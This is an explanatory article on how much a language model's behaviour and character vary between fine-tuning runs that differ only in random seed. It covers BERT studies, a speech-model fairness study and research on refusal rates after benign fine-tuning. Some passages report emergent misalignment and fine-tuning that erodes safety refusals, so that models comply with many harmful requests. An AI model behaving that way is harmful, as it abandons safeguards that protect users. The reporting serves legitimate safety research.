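# How much a language model's character varies between identical fine-tuning runs

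## What it means to train the same model twice

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During pretraining, the first phase of training, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns the text predictor into an assistant with a character, meaning stable tendencies in its tone, its traits and opinions, what it refuses and how it treats users. When two assistants differ in character, people usually look for the reason in the developer's choice of post-training data and methods.

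Training uses random numbers, so a developer who runs the same post-training twice gets two models with different weights, which may behave differently. Researchers have examined this variation in refusals, political opinions and a few other behaviours, but few have directly measured personality across repeated training runs.

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the same starting model twice, which means training it further, with the same data and settings each time. A user then asks both resulting models how to open a locked filing cabinet without the key. One refuses, and the other explains how. The recipe is everything the developer fixed in advance: the starting model, the data, the training method and the hyperparameters, which are settings such as how far each training step moves the weights. What can the developer conclude about the recipe from these two answers?

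If two models trained with the same recipe get the same question about filing cabinets, and one refuses while the other answers, the developer has learned very little about whether the models differ. Language models usually pick each token at random from the likely ones, so the model that refused might answer if the user asked again. But if the developer asks each model a hundred times, and one refuses 95 times and the other 10, then the models do differ. The recipe can't explain the difference because both models share it, so the recipe alone doesn't determine how a model responds to this question. Someone who trained only the first model and saw 95 refusals in a hundred might wrongly report that the data teaches models to refuse questions about filing cabinets.

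*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes conclusions about an artifact, which is one trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. A run is one execution of the procedure and yields one artifact. The seed is the number that sets a run's random choices. The paper summarises a procedure by its average score over all the seeds one might have used. A researcher can estimate that average, and the spread around it, only by training several times.

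### The training methods in brief

A model straight out of pretraining continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the pretrained-only Llama 3.1 405B Base completed a half-sentence about the American president in 2006 with the right name, then continued with a jumble of unrelated facts. Post-training fixes this with some combination of the following methods.

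Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but applies it to example conversations, so the model learns to produce answers like those in the data. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) explains how to do this with a simple loss (the quantity that training reduces) and without reinforcement learning.

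*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method in which the model samples a group of answers to each question and training strengthens the ones that score well. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each answer's weight as its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the spread of rewards in the group.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can carry out any of these with fewer computing resources. The method, described in *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021), freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. If W₀ is a frozen weight matrix, the model uses W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA, where A has only r rows, B has only r columns, and α is a scaling constant.

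### What a seed sets, and what it leaves open

A computer generates random numbers by running a fixed formula from the seed, so the same seed gives the same numbers. In a fine-tuning run, these numbers can determine several things, including the order of the examples. The model trains on one small batch at a time, and each update starts from the weights left by earlier batches, so a different order changes the sequence of weights. Many recipes also shrink the step size towards the end, so a late example changes the weights less than it would have earlier.

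With LoRA, the seed also sets the initial values of the added weights. B starts at zero and A at random Gaussian values, as *AILoRA* (2025) describes. The product BA is then zero, so every run begins with exactly the behaviour of the starting model. The random A still affects training from the first step. While B is zero, the gradient for A is also zero, so only B changes. Under plain gradient descent with step size η, the first change to the full matrix is −η(α/r)²·G·AᵀA, where G is the gradient computed from the data. Multiplying by AᵀA limits this change to at most r directions out of what may be thousands, and a different seed gives different directions. Full fine-tuning adjusts the original weights directly, so it has no added matrices to initialise.

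Some training recipes use dropout, which switches off a random subset of the network's internal values at each step so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. The seed determines which values are switched off. In reinforcement learning, it also determines which answers the model samples, and small differences between runs can grow as a result. A behaviour that appears in 1% of a model's answers has about an 8% chance of appearing at least once in a group of eight. If it appears in one run and scores well, training makes it more likely to appear again. Training cannot strengthen the behaviour in another run until the model samples it there.

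A new seed changes different things in different studies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tunes models to reason in Greek, and its seed sets both the A matrices and the order of the data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026), the post-training seed sets only the order of the examples. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) varies the pretraining seed, which sets the starting values of the entire network and the order of the data. If one study finds a wider spread than another, part of the reason may be that its seed controls more.

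Fixing the seed does not make two runs identical either. GPUs, the chips that do the training, compute parts of a long sum in parallel and then combine them in an order that can change from one run to the next. The order can affect the total because floating-point arithmetic rounds every intermediate result. In standard double precision, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) lists further causes in the software, such as libraries that choose among algorithms automatically. It also cites work by Summers and Dinneen in which a one-bit change to the initial weights led to a very different final model, so one can't assume that such tiny errors will cancel out. In short post-training tests by Chang and colleagues, runs with the same starting model and seed began to differ in loss at the third step.

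Models with different weights can still have the same character. Two runs of one recipe see the same examples and will probably behave much alike on prompts that resemble them. They may differ more on other prompts, because many settings of the weights can fit the data about equally well and still disagree on questions the data doesn't cover. Researchers often use such questions to measure character. An extreme example is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) recount the experiment behind the term, in which Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code and it then misbehaved on unrelated queries. The code examples don't specify how the model should respond to those queries, which gives some reason to suspect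 that its responses depend partly on chance.

### Three ways for a score to change

A refusal rate is the share of requests in a test set that a model declines. If one team reports a refusal rate of 61% for a training recipe and another reports 49% for the same recipe, the second team may have trained a new model, sampled new answers from the first team's model, or used different test prompts. Any of these can change the refusal rate.

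Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a formula for the part that does not involve retraining. Prediction noise is the variation when one model answers the same question again. Data noise comes from having picked these questions and not others that would have served equally well. By the law of total variance the two add up:

total variance = variance, across questions, of the model's average score on each + average, across questions, of the variance among repeated answers

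Averaging over many answers per question shrinks prediction noise towards zero, but reducing data noise requires more questions. Wang also counts changes of training seed as prediction noise, which is consistent because one could in principle retrain before every answer. Hardly anybody can afford to do that, and it is safer to treat variation from training separately. Sampling noise is the variation in a score when one fixed model answers the same prompts again. Between-run variance is the spread of a trait across the models that one recipe produces with different seeds.

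Fraser and colleagues make the same distinction, using "repeatability" for testing one model again and "reproducibility" for training again with a new seed and then testing. To help tell the two apart, they also test at temperature zero. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, and at zero the model always picks the most likely one. They attribute any spread that remains between their models at that setting to the training seed.

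An invented example shows why the distinction matters. One recipe, three seeds, and three evaluations of each resulting model on the same prompts give these refusal rates:

| | Evaluation 1 | Evaluation 2 | Evaluation 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 62% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
| Run 2 | 48% | 49% | 50% | 49% |
| Run 3 | 55% | 56% | 54% | 55% |

The usual measure of spread is the standard deviation, which is calculated by squaring each value's distance from the average, adding up the squares, dividing by one less than the number of values, and taking the square root. Within run 1 the distances are 1, −1 and 0, so the standard deviation is 1 percentage point. The averages of the three runs are 6, −6 and 0 points from their common average of 55%, so their standard deviation is 6 points. *Signal and Noise* (2025) defines seed noise this way, as the standard deviation across models trained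 with the same configuration but different seeds.

A researcher who could afford only run 1 would have only the top row. If she evaluated the model a hundred times instead of three, the uncertainty from sampling would fall to a tenth of a point. Writing ten thousand more prompts would also reduce the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. She would then know run 1's refusal rate very precisely, but she could not tell from her data that the same recipe also produces a model with a rate of 49%.

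The algebra is short. On a fixed set of prompts, if σ²(run) is the between-run variance and σ²(sampling) the variance between evaluations of one model, then a run's average over K evaluations varies from run to run with variance

σ²(run) + σ²(sampling)/K

In the table that comes to 36, of which sampling contributes about a third of one unit. Raising K shrinks only the second term, and shrinking the first requires averaging over several runs. The choice of prompts matters less in this table than it may seem, because all three models answered the same ones, and an unusually provocative set would raise all three rates roughly together.

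Kirouane and Petrocheilos compare training the same model twice to calibrating an instrument. Before claiming that two objects differ in length, a researcher should measure one object twice to see how precise the ruler is. The error bars that papers usually print reflect which test items the researchers happened to draw, but not how much the model would change if they trained it again.

### How often, and on which prompts

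So far the trait has been a single number per model, but two runs can match on that number and still behave differently. If two runs each refuse 50 of 100 requests, they might refuse the same 50, or share 40 refusals and each refuse 10 requests that the other answers, or have no refusals in common.

Van der Wal and colleagues report accuracy for each seed and, separately, how much two seeds agree on individual answers. They measure agreement with Cohen's κ, which corrects for matches expected by chance: κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. With 40 refusals in common, the two runs agree on 80 of the 100 requests (40 that both refuse and 40 that both answer). Chance would produce agreement on 50, so κ is 0.6.

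Chang and colleagues measure more finely, drawing 20 answers to every prompt and recording the share that are not refusals. They then correlate one model's shares with another's across the prompts. Because 20 answers give only a rough estimate for each prompt, even two sets of answers from the same model would not correlate perfectly, so they correct for this.

The refusal rate can also change between runs while the pattern of refusals stays largely the same. If one run refuses 50 requests and another refuses 30, all of them among those 50, the second model is much more permissive, but the two largely agree on which requests are the worst. A reader needs the rate to judge how strict a recipe makes its models, and the pattern to find the particular prompts that get past a model's refusals. Studies with repeated runs find that the seed affects the rate and the pattern differently, so a finding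 that it hardly matters for one doesn't show that it hardly matters for the other.

### Comparing two models with one base

Most claims about how post-training affects character rest on a same-base comparison. Researchers compare models that share a base but had different post-training, and attribute the differences between them to the post-training. The base model is the model a fine-tuning run starts from. It may be only pretrained or already instruction-tuned, as when a user fine-tunes a finished assistant.

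Lambert compares two models from the Tülu 3 family that share a pretrained base. One had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the other had DPO as well. When asked about reinforcement learning from human feedback, the SFT model gave four paragraphs of plain prose, while the DPO model gave a longer answer full of numbered lists and bold headings. Lambert attributes the added structure and length to the preference training. He is very probably right, though a single pair of answers is not enough to show it. Long answers have followed preference training so often that several public evaluations now correct for length.

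Models A and B, fine-tuned from the same base with different recipes, share an architecture, pretraining data, and the effects of chance during pretraining, but chance in post-training can still make them differ. The observed difference between them is the sum of the difference between their recipes' averages, the difference in how far each run landed from its recipe's average, and sampling noise. One model per recipe is not enough to separate the first two. A claimed effect of the recipe has to exceed the noise floor, which is the difference that two runs of one recipe can show by chance, and estimating that floor takes repeated runs.

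A released model may be the best of several runs rather than a typical product of its recipe. Lambert advises teams to train several seeds on their best settings, because the seed can meaningfully affect the final model and a developer benefits from a lucky one. Teams presumably choose among the runs mostly by benchmark scores, and we can't tell from the released model alone whether its character is also unusual among those runs.

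## Early evidence from BERT and a 2026 test on speech models

Much of the early evidence on fine-tuning seeds comes from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT learns in pretraining to fill in missing words, not to write answers. To use it for a task, researchers add a classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's internal values into one of a few labels, and fine-tune the whole network on labelled examples. The classifier starts from random weights, so in this work the seed sets those weights as well as the order of the examples. BERT is small by today's standards, so researchers could fine-tune it hundreds of times.

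### 2,100 runs of one recipe

Dodge, Ilharco and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models*, used separate random seeds for the classifier's starting weights and the data order so that they could distinguish their effects. They trained a model for every combination of 25 initializations and 25 data orders on each of three small datasets, and for every combination of 15 and 15 on a larger one. Every run started from the same pretrained BERT, which had not yet been fine-tuned. The new classifier accounts for 2,048 of the model's 340 million parameters.

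The tasks are to decide whether two sentences mean nearly the same thing (MRPC), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE), whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), and whether a film review is positive (SST). A perfect model scores 1 on each task, and the last three columns give standard deviations in hundredths of a point.

| Task | Training examples | Runs | All runs | Same initialization | Same data order |
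|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 3,700 | 625 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 5.9 |
| RTE | 2,500 | 625 | 6.9 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| CoLA | 8,600 | 625 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 9.5 |
| SST | 67,000 | 225 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

The spread on the small datasets is more than twenty times the spread on SST. On MRPC and RTE, the scores form two separate peaks, one for runs that learned the task and one for runs that diverged partway through training. The diverged runs scored about as well as a model that always gives the most common label, which on RTE means 53%. Much of the spread is therefore the gap between working models and broken ones. A developer would notice and discard a broken model, so these figures probably overstate how much two usable models differ.

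*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) separates real differences in quality from luck with the test items. Across 1,000 fine-tuning runs on MRPC for each of two sizes of BERT, the error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points for the smaller model and 2.24 for the larger. Some of that spread arises because equally good models get different items right in a small test set. The paper estimates that an unlimited test set would reduce the standard deviation to 0.21 points for the smaller model and 2.08 for the larger. Choosing the top 15% of the smaller model's seeds by validation score gained 0.09 points on the test set, so most of their apparent advantage didn't carry over to new items from the same task.

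The last two columns of the table show how much each source of chance contributed. On MRPC, fixing the initialization lowers the standard deviation from 6.1 to 5.8, and fixing the order lowers it to 5.9. In terms of variance, the initialization accounts for about 10% of the total and the order for about 6%. These figures are consistent with Dodge and colleagues' conclusion that the two contribute comparably, but most of the variance comes from neither one alone. It depends on the combination of initialization and order, and perhaps on dropout, which was on in every run and which they did not vary separately. On SST, fixing the initialization makes no visible difference, and fixing the order removes about a quarter of the variance. Dodge and colleagues suggest that order matters more here because a larger dataset has more examples to order and gives the classifier more updates in which to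 move away from its starting point.

They also argue that some seeds are better than others. For each task they compared the best initialization with the worst, and the best data order with the worst, and all eight differences were statistically significant. But even if seeds made no lasting difference, the best and worst of 25 would still differ by luck, typically enough for a p-value of around 0.01. Five of the eight p-values lie between 0.003 and 0.033, close to what luck would give. The evidence is much stronger for the other three comparisons, which are initializations on MRPC and RTE and data orders on SST.

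### Same score, different grammar

A diverged run can be identified by its score, but McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found differences that the usual score doesn't reveal. They fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, a dataset in which the model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it, or neither. Only the classifier's initial weights and the data order varied. On held-out MNLI examples, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models chosen at random gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples.

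A model can do well on MNLI by using a shortcut, such as answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever it uses only words from the first. McCoy and colleagues therefore also used HANS, a test set with many sentence pairs where such shortcuts give the wrong answer. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19% and a standard deviation of 17 points. Guessing would give 50%, so a model near 0% was applying the shortcut almost every time.

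The models did not vary on every unusual kind of sentence, however. All 100 scored between 0% and 4% on passive sentences, where the shortcut is to infer "the senators helped the managers" from "the senators were helped by the managers". MNLI evidently did not teach the models to handle these pairs, yet they all made the same mistake. When the training data has a gap, runs can differ, but something else, such as what BERT learned in pretraining, can still lead them all to the same answer.

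McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many low points that fit the training data equally well, and that the initial weights and data order determine which one a run reaches. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues that supports this. In that work, the models that did relatively well on the misleading word-overlap sentences and the models that relied on the shortcut lie in separate basins of the loss. A basin is like a valley in which the weights can change from one model's values to another's without the loss rising much. If this is right, the 100 models fall into groups with different strategies, and an average over them may describe few of the models.

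### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, gave the general problem a name. A recipe is underspecified if it could return many different models that all do about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. In symbols, a model f has risk

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)],

the average loss ℓ over inputs X and correct outputs Y from that distribution. Training looks for a model with low risk, and the usual test checks that the risk is low. Neither step can choose between models with equally low risk, even if they behave differently on other inputs, so the seed may settle which one the developer gets.

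Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects β others per day at the start and stays infectious for D days, so early infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D. Fitting the model to the first weeks of data gives that difference but not β and D themselves. The rate is 0.3 per day with β = 0.5 and D = 5, and also with β = 0.4 and D = 10, so both versions match the early data equally well. Yet by the standard formula for the peak, about 23% of the population is infected at once in the first version and about 40% in the second. Measuring how long patients stay infectious would show which version is right, but more data from the first weeks would not.

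Underspecification differs from a fault caused by the training data. D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. Ink helps predict the labels in such data, so we would expect every run to learn to use it. If a fault appears in only some runs, it can't be an inevitable result of the data.

The same paper reports tests for this pattern in several kinds of model. Fifty image classifiers that differed only in seed averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation was 2.4 points on heavily pixelated versions of the photographs but only 0.3 on brightened versions, so changing the test data doesn't always make the runs differ much more.

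D'Amour and colleagues' language experiment tested something closer to character. They pretrained BERT five times with different seeds and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. All 100 fine-tuned models did the task about equally well, and their ratings had correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human ratings. The researchers then measured whether each model rated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", repeated this for many professions, and correlated the results with the share of women in each profession in the United States. That correlation ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7 across the models. Models that rated similarity more accurately were only slightly more likely to have a strong gender association (a rank correlation of 0.21), so one could not have picked out the less stereotyped models by their task scores.

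Sharing a pretrained base would remove only about 30% of this variance, by a rough estimate from the reported F statistic of 9.66. This statistic compares the variation between the five pretrained models with the variation among fine-tuning runs of the same one. With 20 runs per pretrained model, the pretraining seed's share of the variance is about (9.66 − 1)/(9.66 − 1 + 20), or 30%. The other 70% arises in fine-tuning, so two models from one base would still show it. Five pretrained models are too few for a precise estimate, but this one doesn't support the idea that a common base makes fine-tuning seeds unimportant.

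### Equal averages, different answers

In the results so far, the runs agreed on familiar data and differed elsewhere. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Bui, Savova and Wang (2025) checked whether models with similar average scores also give the same individual answers. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor of BERT, and the more recent Llama 3.2 3B with ten seeds each on twelve language tasks. For each task, they report the spread of the average score and the "consistency", the share of test items to which two models give the same answer, averaged over all 45 pairs of seeds.

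On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension task, the Llama models averaged 80.1% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.57 points. (The paper labels this figure a variance, but its formula takes the square root.) Despite the similar scores, two of the models disagreed on 13.3% of the items. They were both right on 73.5% and both wrong on 13.2%, so one model got right about a third of the items the other got wrong.

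The Llama runs used LoRA, and their average scores varied much less than RoBERTa's on most tasks. Bui and colleagues think LoRA is a likely reason, because it trains only about 2.3 million parameters. The comparison can't establish that, since the two models also differ in size, architecture and pretraining. RoBERTa's standard deviation of 13.3 points on MultiRC may also reflect a few failed runs like those Dodge and colleagues saw. Llama's individual answers were generally no more consistent between runs than RoBERTa's.

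This matters most when someone acts on a single answer. *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs* raises the problem for language models that make predictions from tables of data in finance and healthcare, where a different seed can change the prediction for the same input. A loan applicant's result could depend on the seed even if the model's average accuracy is stable.

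### Six seeds of a speech model

Most of these experiments used older models with a randomly initialized classifier, so they don't show whether modern models have the same problem. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) tested a current model, Granite-Speech-2B, which turns recordings into text by passing encoded audio through a connecting module called the projector to an instruction-tuned language model. They continued training the projector and a set of LoRA weights on 460 hours of audiobook recordings from the LibriSpeech collection, using six different seeds.

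Word error rate, the usual measure of such a system, is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. On held-out LibriSpeech recordings, the six models were within 0.04 points of each other. On Common Voice, a different collection of speech, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the model with the best LibriSpeech score did worst. The spread is wider partly because Common Voice is harder, so Ginjala and colleagues divided each standard deviation by the average error rate. The result was 1.1% on clean LibriSpeech recordings, 4.7% on difficult ones and 18.6% on Common Voice. Difficulty explains some of the rise, but the change of data seems to explain more. A version with 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern over three seeds, with a spread of 0.06 points on LibriSpeech and 2.66 on Common Voice.

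The researchers were mainly interested in fairness. On a third collection, Fair-Speech, they measured the gap between the ethnic groups with the highest and lowest error rates, divided by the overall error rate. They also varied how strongly the projector compresses the audio, to compare the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate design choice. Across nine models, covering every combination of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%. For the gender and age gaps, compression accounted for around 90% of the variation.

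The seed could affect training only through dropout and the order of the data, because every run started its adjustable weights from the released model's values. To separate the two, Ginjala and colleagues retrained with four of the seeds and dropout switched off. The standard deviation across models was still 78% of its value with dropout for the ethnicity gap, and between 92% and 96% for three other measures. This points to data order as the main cause of the differences.

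That doesn't prove it, though, because the researchers did not force the GPUs to add numbers in a fixed order or control the parallel processes that load the data, so rounding could also have made the runs drift apart. Training several times with one seed and no dropout would show how large that drift is. The 78% is also less decisive than it looks, because in terms of variance it is 0.78², or 61%, which would leave room for a sizeable contribution from dropout. The estimate is also rough, since it comes from only four models.

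The evidence is mixed on whether more training data makes the runs more alike. Going from 100 to 460 hours of clean recordings made the spread between seeds 1.37 times as large. When Ginjala and colleagues went on to 960 hours and included more difficult speech, the standard deviation from the seed exceeded that from compression in 6 of 30 comparisons, down from 23. The variety of the data may therefore matter more than the quantity. They tried to separate the two effects with a mixed dataset the same size as the clean one, but with six seeds neither effect was statistically significant.

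### A prediction for character

These studies score labels, similarity ratings and transcripts rather than character traits. The gender associations in BERT come closest, but they belong to a model that rates sentences and doesn't hold conversations. Still, the results suggest that traits should vary little between runs when the fine-tuning data determines them, and more when it doesn't. For example, two runs will probably both write in short, plain paragraphs if every example conversation does, but their opinions on assisted dying could differ more if no example mentions it.

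The passive sentences in HANS are a reason not to expect variation in every trait the data leaves open. An assistant's base model may already lean strongly towards one opinion, and fine-tuning on unrelated conversations may leave it in place in every run. An instruction-tuned base has also been through earlier post-training, which can settle traits that the new data doesn't cover. Post-training usually doesn't add a randomly initialized classifier, so it lacks one source of variation in the BERT experiments, although the speech models varied a good deal without it.

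To test the prediction fairly, a researcher would also have to classify the traits as open or not before comparing the runs, for instance by counting how many training examples bear on each. A researcher who classified them afterwards could label every trait that varied as open, and the prediction could never fail.

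## Refusals after ordinary fine-tuning, with five seeds per recipe

Refusals are a good test of this prediction because ordinary fine-tuning data rarely contains harmful requests. An assistant's response to such requests therefore depends on what remains of its earlier safety training, which fine-tuning easily damages. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned safety-trained models on just 100 harmless examples. The share of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer rose from near 0% to as much as 85.7%. They argue that the model's internal activations still distinguish harmful requests, but its last layers no longer turn this into a refusal. If small changes to a few layers can have such a large effect, the small differences between two runs might also affect refusals.

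Most experiments in this area can't show whether refusals vary between identical runs, because researchers usually train each model only once. In *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, for example, Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026) compare defences against harmful fine-tuning with one run per configuration, no fixed seed and ten test prompts. The best refusal rate after the attack was 50%, or five of the ten prompts. They describe their result as an observed pattern that they have not resolved statistically. Fraser and colleagues, by contrast, trained every model five times.

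### Twenty runs and 440 requests

Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned two small open models, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral AI's Mistral-7B-v0.3, separately on Dolly and Alpaca, two popular collections of everyday instructions with answers. They used versions without safety-related questions and cut Alpaca to the size of Dolly, 14,624 pairs. They trained each model on each dataset with five seeds, for 20 runs in total. Each run used LoRA and made five passes (epochs) through the data. They saved the model after each epoch, which gave 100 saved models.

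They tested the models on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests with ten in each of 44 categories, such as hate speech, financial crime and unqualified medical advice. A second language model, trained for this purpose, judged whether each answer gave substantial help. The harmfulness score is the share of requests that got such help, so a model that scores 0.73 refused or didn't substantially help with 27% of them. The judge's agreement with human raters is 0.81 by Cohen's κ.

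In the most extreme case, a Llama model fine-tuned on Dolly for four epochs might score 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the seed. The lower-scoring run helped with about 321 of the requests and the higher-scoring run with about 361, which means the lower-scoring run refused about 50% more requests.

Fine-tuning raised the score substantially above that of the starting model for both models and both datasets. One run would therefore probably have been enough to discover that fine-tuning on this data makes these models more compliant, but not to measure by how much. It would also be a poor basis for comparing defences. Suppose a team fine-tunes Llama on Dolly in the usual way and gets 0.82, then repeats the training with a new safety precaution and gets 0.73. The team could report a nine-point improvement from a precaution that does nothing. (Nine points is the range over five runs, which still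 has to be converted into a threshold for such claims.)

The rise is somewhat hard to interpret because it is unclear which models Fraser and colleagues started from. They describe both as instruction-tuned, but the links in their paper lead to repositories without "Instruct" in the name, where Meta and Mistral AI publish the versions that are only pretrained. If they used those versions, fine-tuning may have raised the scores partly by teaching the models to answer requests of any kind, including harmful ones. The spread between seeds would still be real, but it would reflect how consistently a recipe produces an assistant more than how consistently it weakens an existing assistant's refusals.

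Another experiment compares the effect of the seed with that of the data. Fraser and colleagues had Llama answer the Dolly and Alpaca questions itself, then fine-tuned it on its own answers, again with five seeds per dataset. These models were far less harmful than those trained on the original answers. On Dolly, they were slightly safer than the starting model after one epoch, but slightly less safe by the end of training. The questions and training method were the same in both versions, so the difference must come from the answers. Few studies in this literature make such a comparison using the same base model and repeated runs on both sides.

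### How much of the gap is sampling noise?

Fraser and colleagues mention the scores of 0.73 and 0.82 while discussing results at temperature 0.7. At that setting a model's answers change each time, so part of the gap may be sampling noise. There is a limit to how large that part can be. If a model helps with a share p of n requests, the standard deviation of its score between evaluations is at most

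√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.775 × 0.225/440) ≈ 0.020,

taking p halfway between the two scores. The noise reaches this maximum only if the model has the same 77.5% chance of helping with every request. Real models help with some requests almost every time and with others almost never, which makes the score steadier. Five evaluations of one fixed model typically span about 2.3 standard deviations, or 4.6 points at most. The observed gap is nine. It is also the largest among 20 combinations of model, dataset and epoch at that temperature, so one should expect some luck in it, but the seed probably accounts for a good part.

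Testing at temperature 0 more directly separates the effect of the training seed from that of random sampling, and Fraser and colleagues also ran the judge at that setting. With the same prompts and no random choice of tokens, any remaining gap between two runs of a recipe should come from the training seed, apart from rounding effects.

Temperature 0 can also exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose one run gives a 51% chance to a first word that begins a refusal and 49% to one that begins a helpful answer, and another run gives the reverse. At temperature 0, the first model always refuses and the second always helps, but at temperature 1 a user could hardly tell them apart. A score at temperature 0 is therefore good for detecting an effect of the seed, but the effect may be smaller for people who use the model at a higher temperature.

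### Asking one model twenty times

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how much refusals vary from sampling alone, without training anything. Larsen gave 876 harmful requests to four instruction-tuned models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, under 20 sampling settings (four temperatures with five seeds each). A judge model labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The flip rate, the share of requests whose label changed at least once across the 20 answers, averaged 24.9% and ranged from 18.4% for Gemma 3 12B to 27.7% for Qwen3 8B.

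Larsen's seeds are different because they control which tokens are sampled from a finished model, whose weights never change. Chang and colleagues distinguish the two sources of variation in their review of earlier work, citing Fraser and colleagues for the fine-tuning seed and Larsen for sampling.

A flip rate therefore can't be used to infer how much refusals vary between training runs. One recipe might always produce models that refuse the same 330 of 440 requests every time and refuse each of the other 110 with 50% probability. The flip rate would be about 25%, even though the training seed made no difference. Another recipe might produce models that never change their answers, giving a flip rate of zero, even though one run refuses 400 requests and the next refuses 300.

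A high flip rate can also add little noise to an overall score. In the coin-tossing example, a quarter of the 440 requests flip, but the total number of refusals has a standard deviation of only √(110 × 0.25), or about five requests, which is 1.2 percentage points. The flip rate also rises with the number of attempts per request. A request with a 5% chance of an unusual label on each attempt has a 64% chance of producing at least one in 20 attempts.

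The flips are concentrated in certain kinds of request. In a closer study of Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the requests related to copyright were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 answers had the same label, while none of the 15 about self-harm were. Larsen suggests that answers vary when it is unclear whether a request is harmful. Such requests would be a reasonable place to look for differences between training runs, though his data can't show whether they occur there.

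Larsen's results also show that temperature 0 does not perfectly isolate the training seed, since between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests flipped even at that setting, depending on the model. Some of the flips came from the hardware. Qwen 2.5 7B gave identical text in all five attempts for only 17.6% of requests. Others came from the judge, which labelled identical answers differently for 9 of the 154 requests where Qwen's text never changed. Larsen ran that judge at its default temperature of 1, whereas Fraser and colleagues ran theirs at 0, so they probably had less of this noise. Even if 12% of their 440 requests each had a 50% chance of either label, independently of the others, the standard deviation of the score would be only about 0.8 points, which is small enough to detect a gap of several points between two runs.

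### How one run could give the wrong answer about temperature

Fraser and colleagues also asked whether a higher temperature makes a model more harmful. For the fine-tuned Llama models, average harmfulness over five seeds was always a little higher at temperature 0.7 than at 0. But the ranges over the five seeds overlap considerably, and they warn that a researcher with only one Llama model might have reached a different conclusion. They found no clear effect for the Mistral models.

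Suppose, using invented numbers, that run A scores 74% at temperature 0 and 76% at 0.7, while run B scores 78% and 80%. Raising the temperature adds two points in both runs. If one team publishes run B's score at temperature 0 and another publishes run A's at 0.7, a reader who compares them will conclude that a higher temperature lowers the score by two points.

A researcher who tests a single model at both temperatures avoids that mistake because the seed stays the same. In this example, either run would give her the right answer even though the ranges overlap, so overlap alone doesn't show that single runs would disagree. Showing that would require the change in each model, and Fraser and colleagues give only the average and range at each temperature. She could still be wrong if temperature affects some runs differently from others, or if sampling noise in one evaluation at 0.7, which can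 have a standard deviation of up to two points, hides a small increase.

### GPT-4o-mini and the limits of the result

In an appendix, Fraser and colleagues repeated part of the study on GPT-4o-mini, a closed instruction-tuned model that customers can fine-tune through OpenAI's website. They trained it on Alpaca five times, at about $17 a run, with a new seed and reshuffled data each time. Unlike in the main study, the fine-tuned models were on average safer than the original. The scores still varied widely between the five runs, at both temperature 0 and 0.7.

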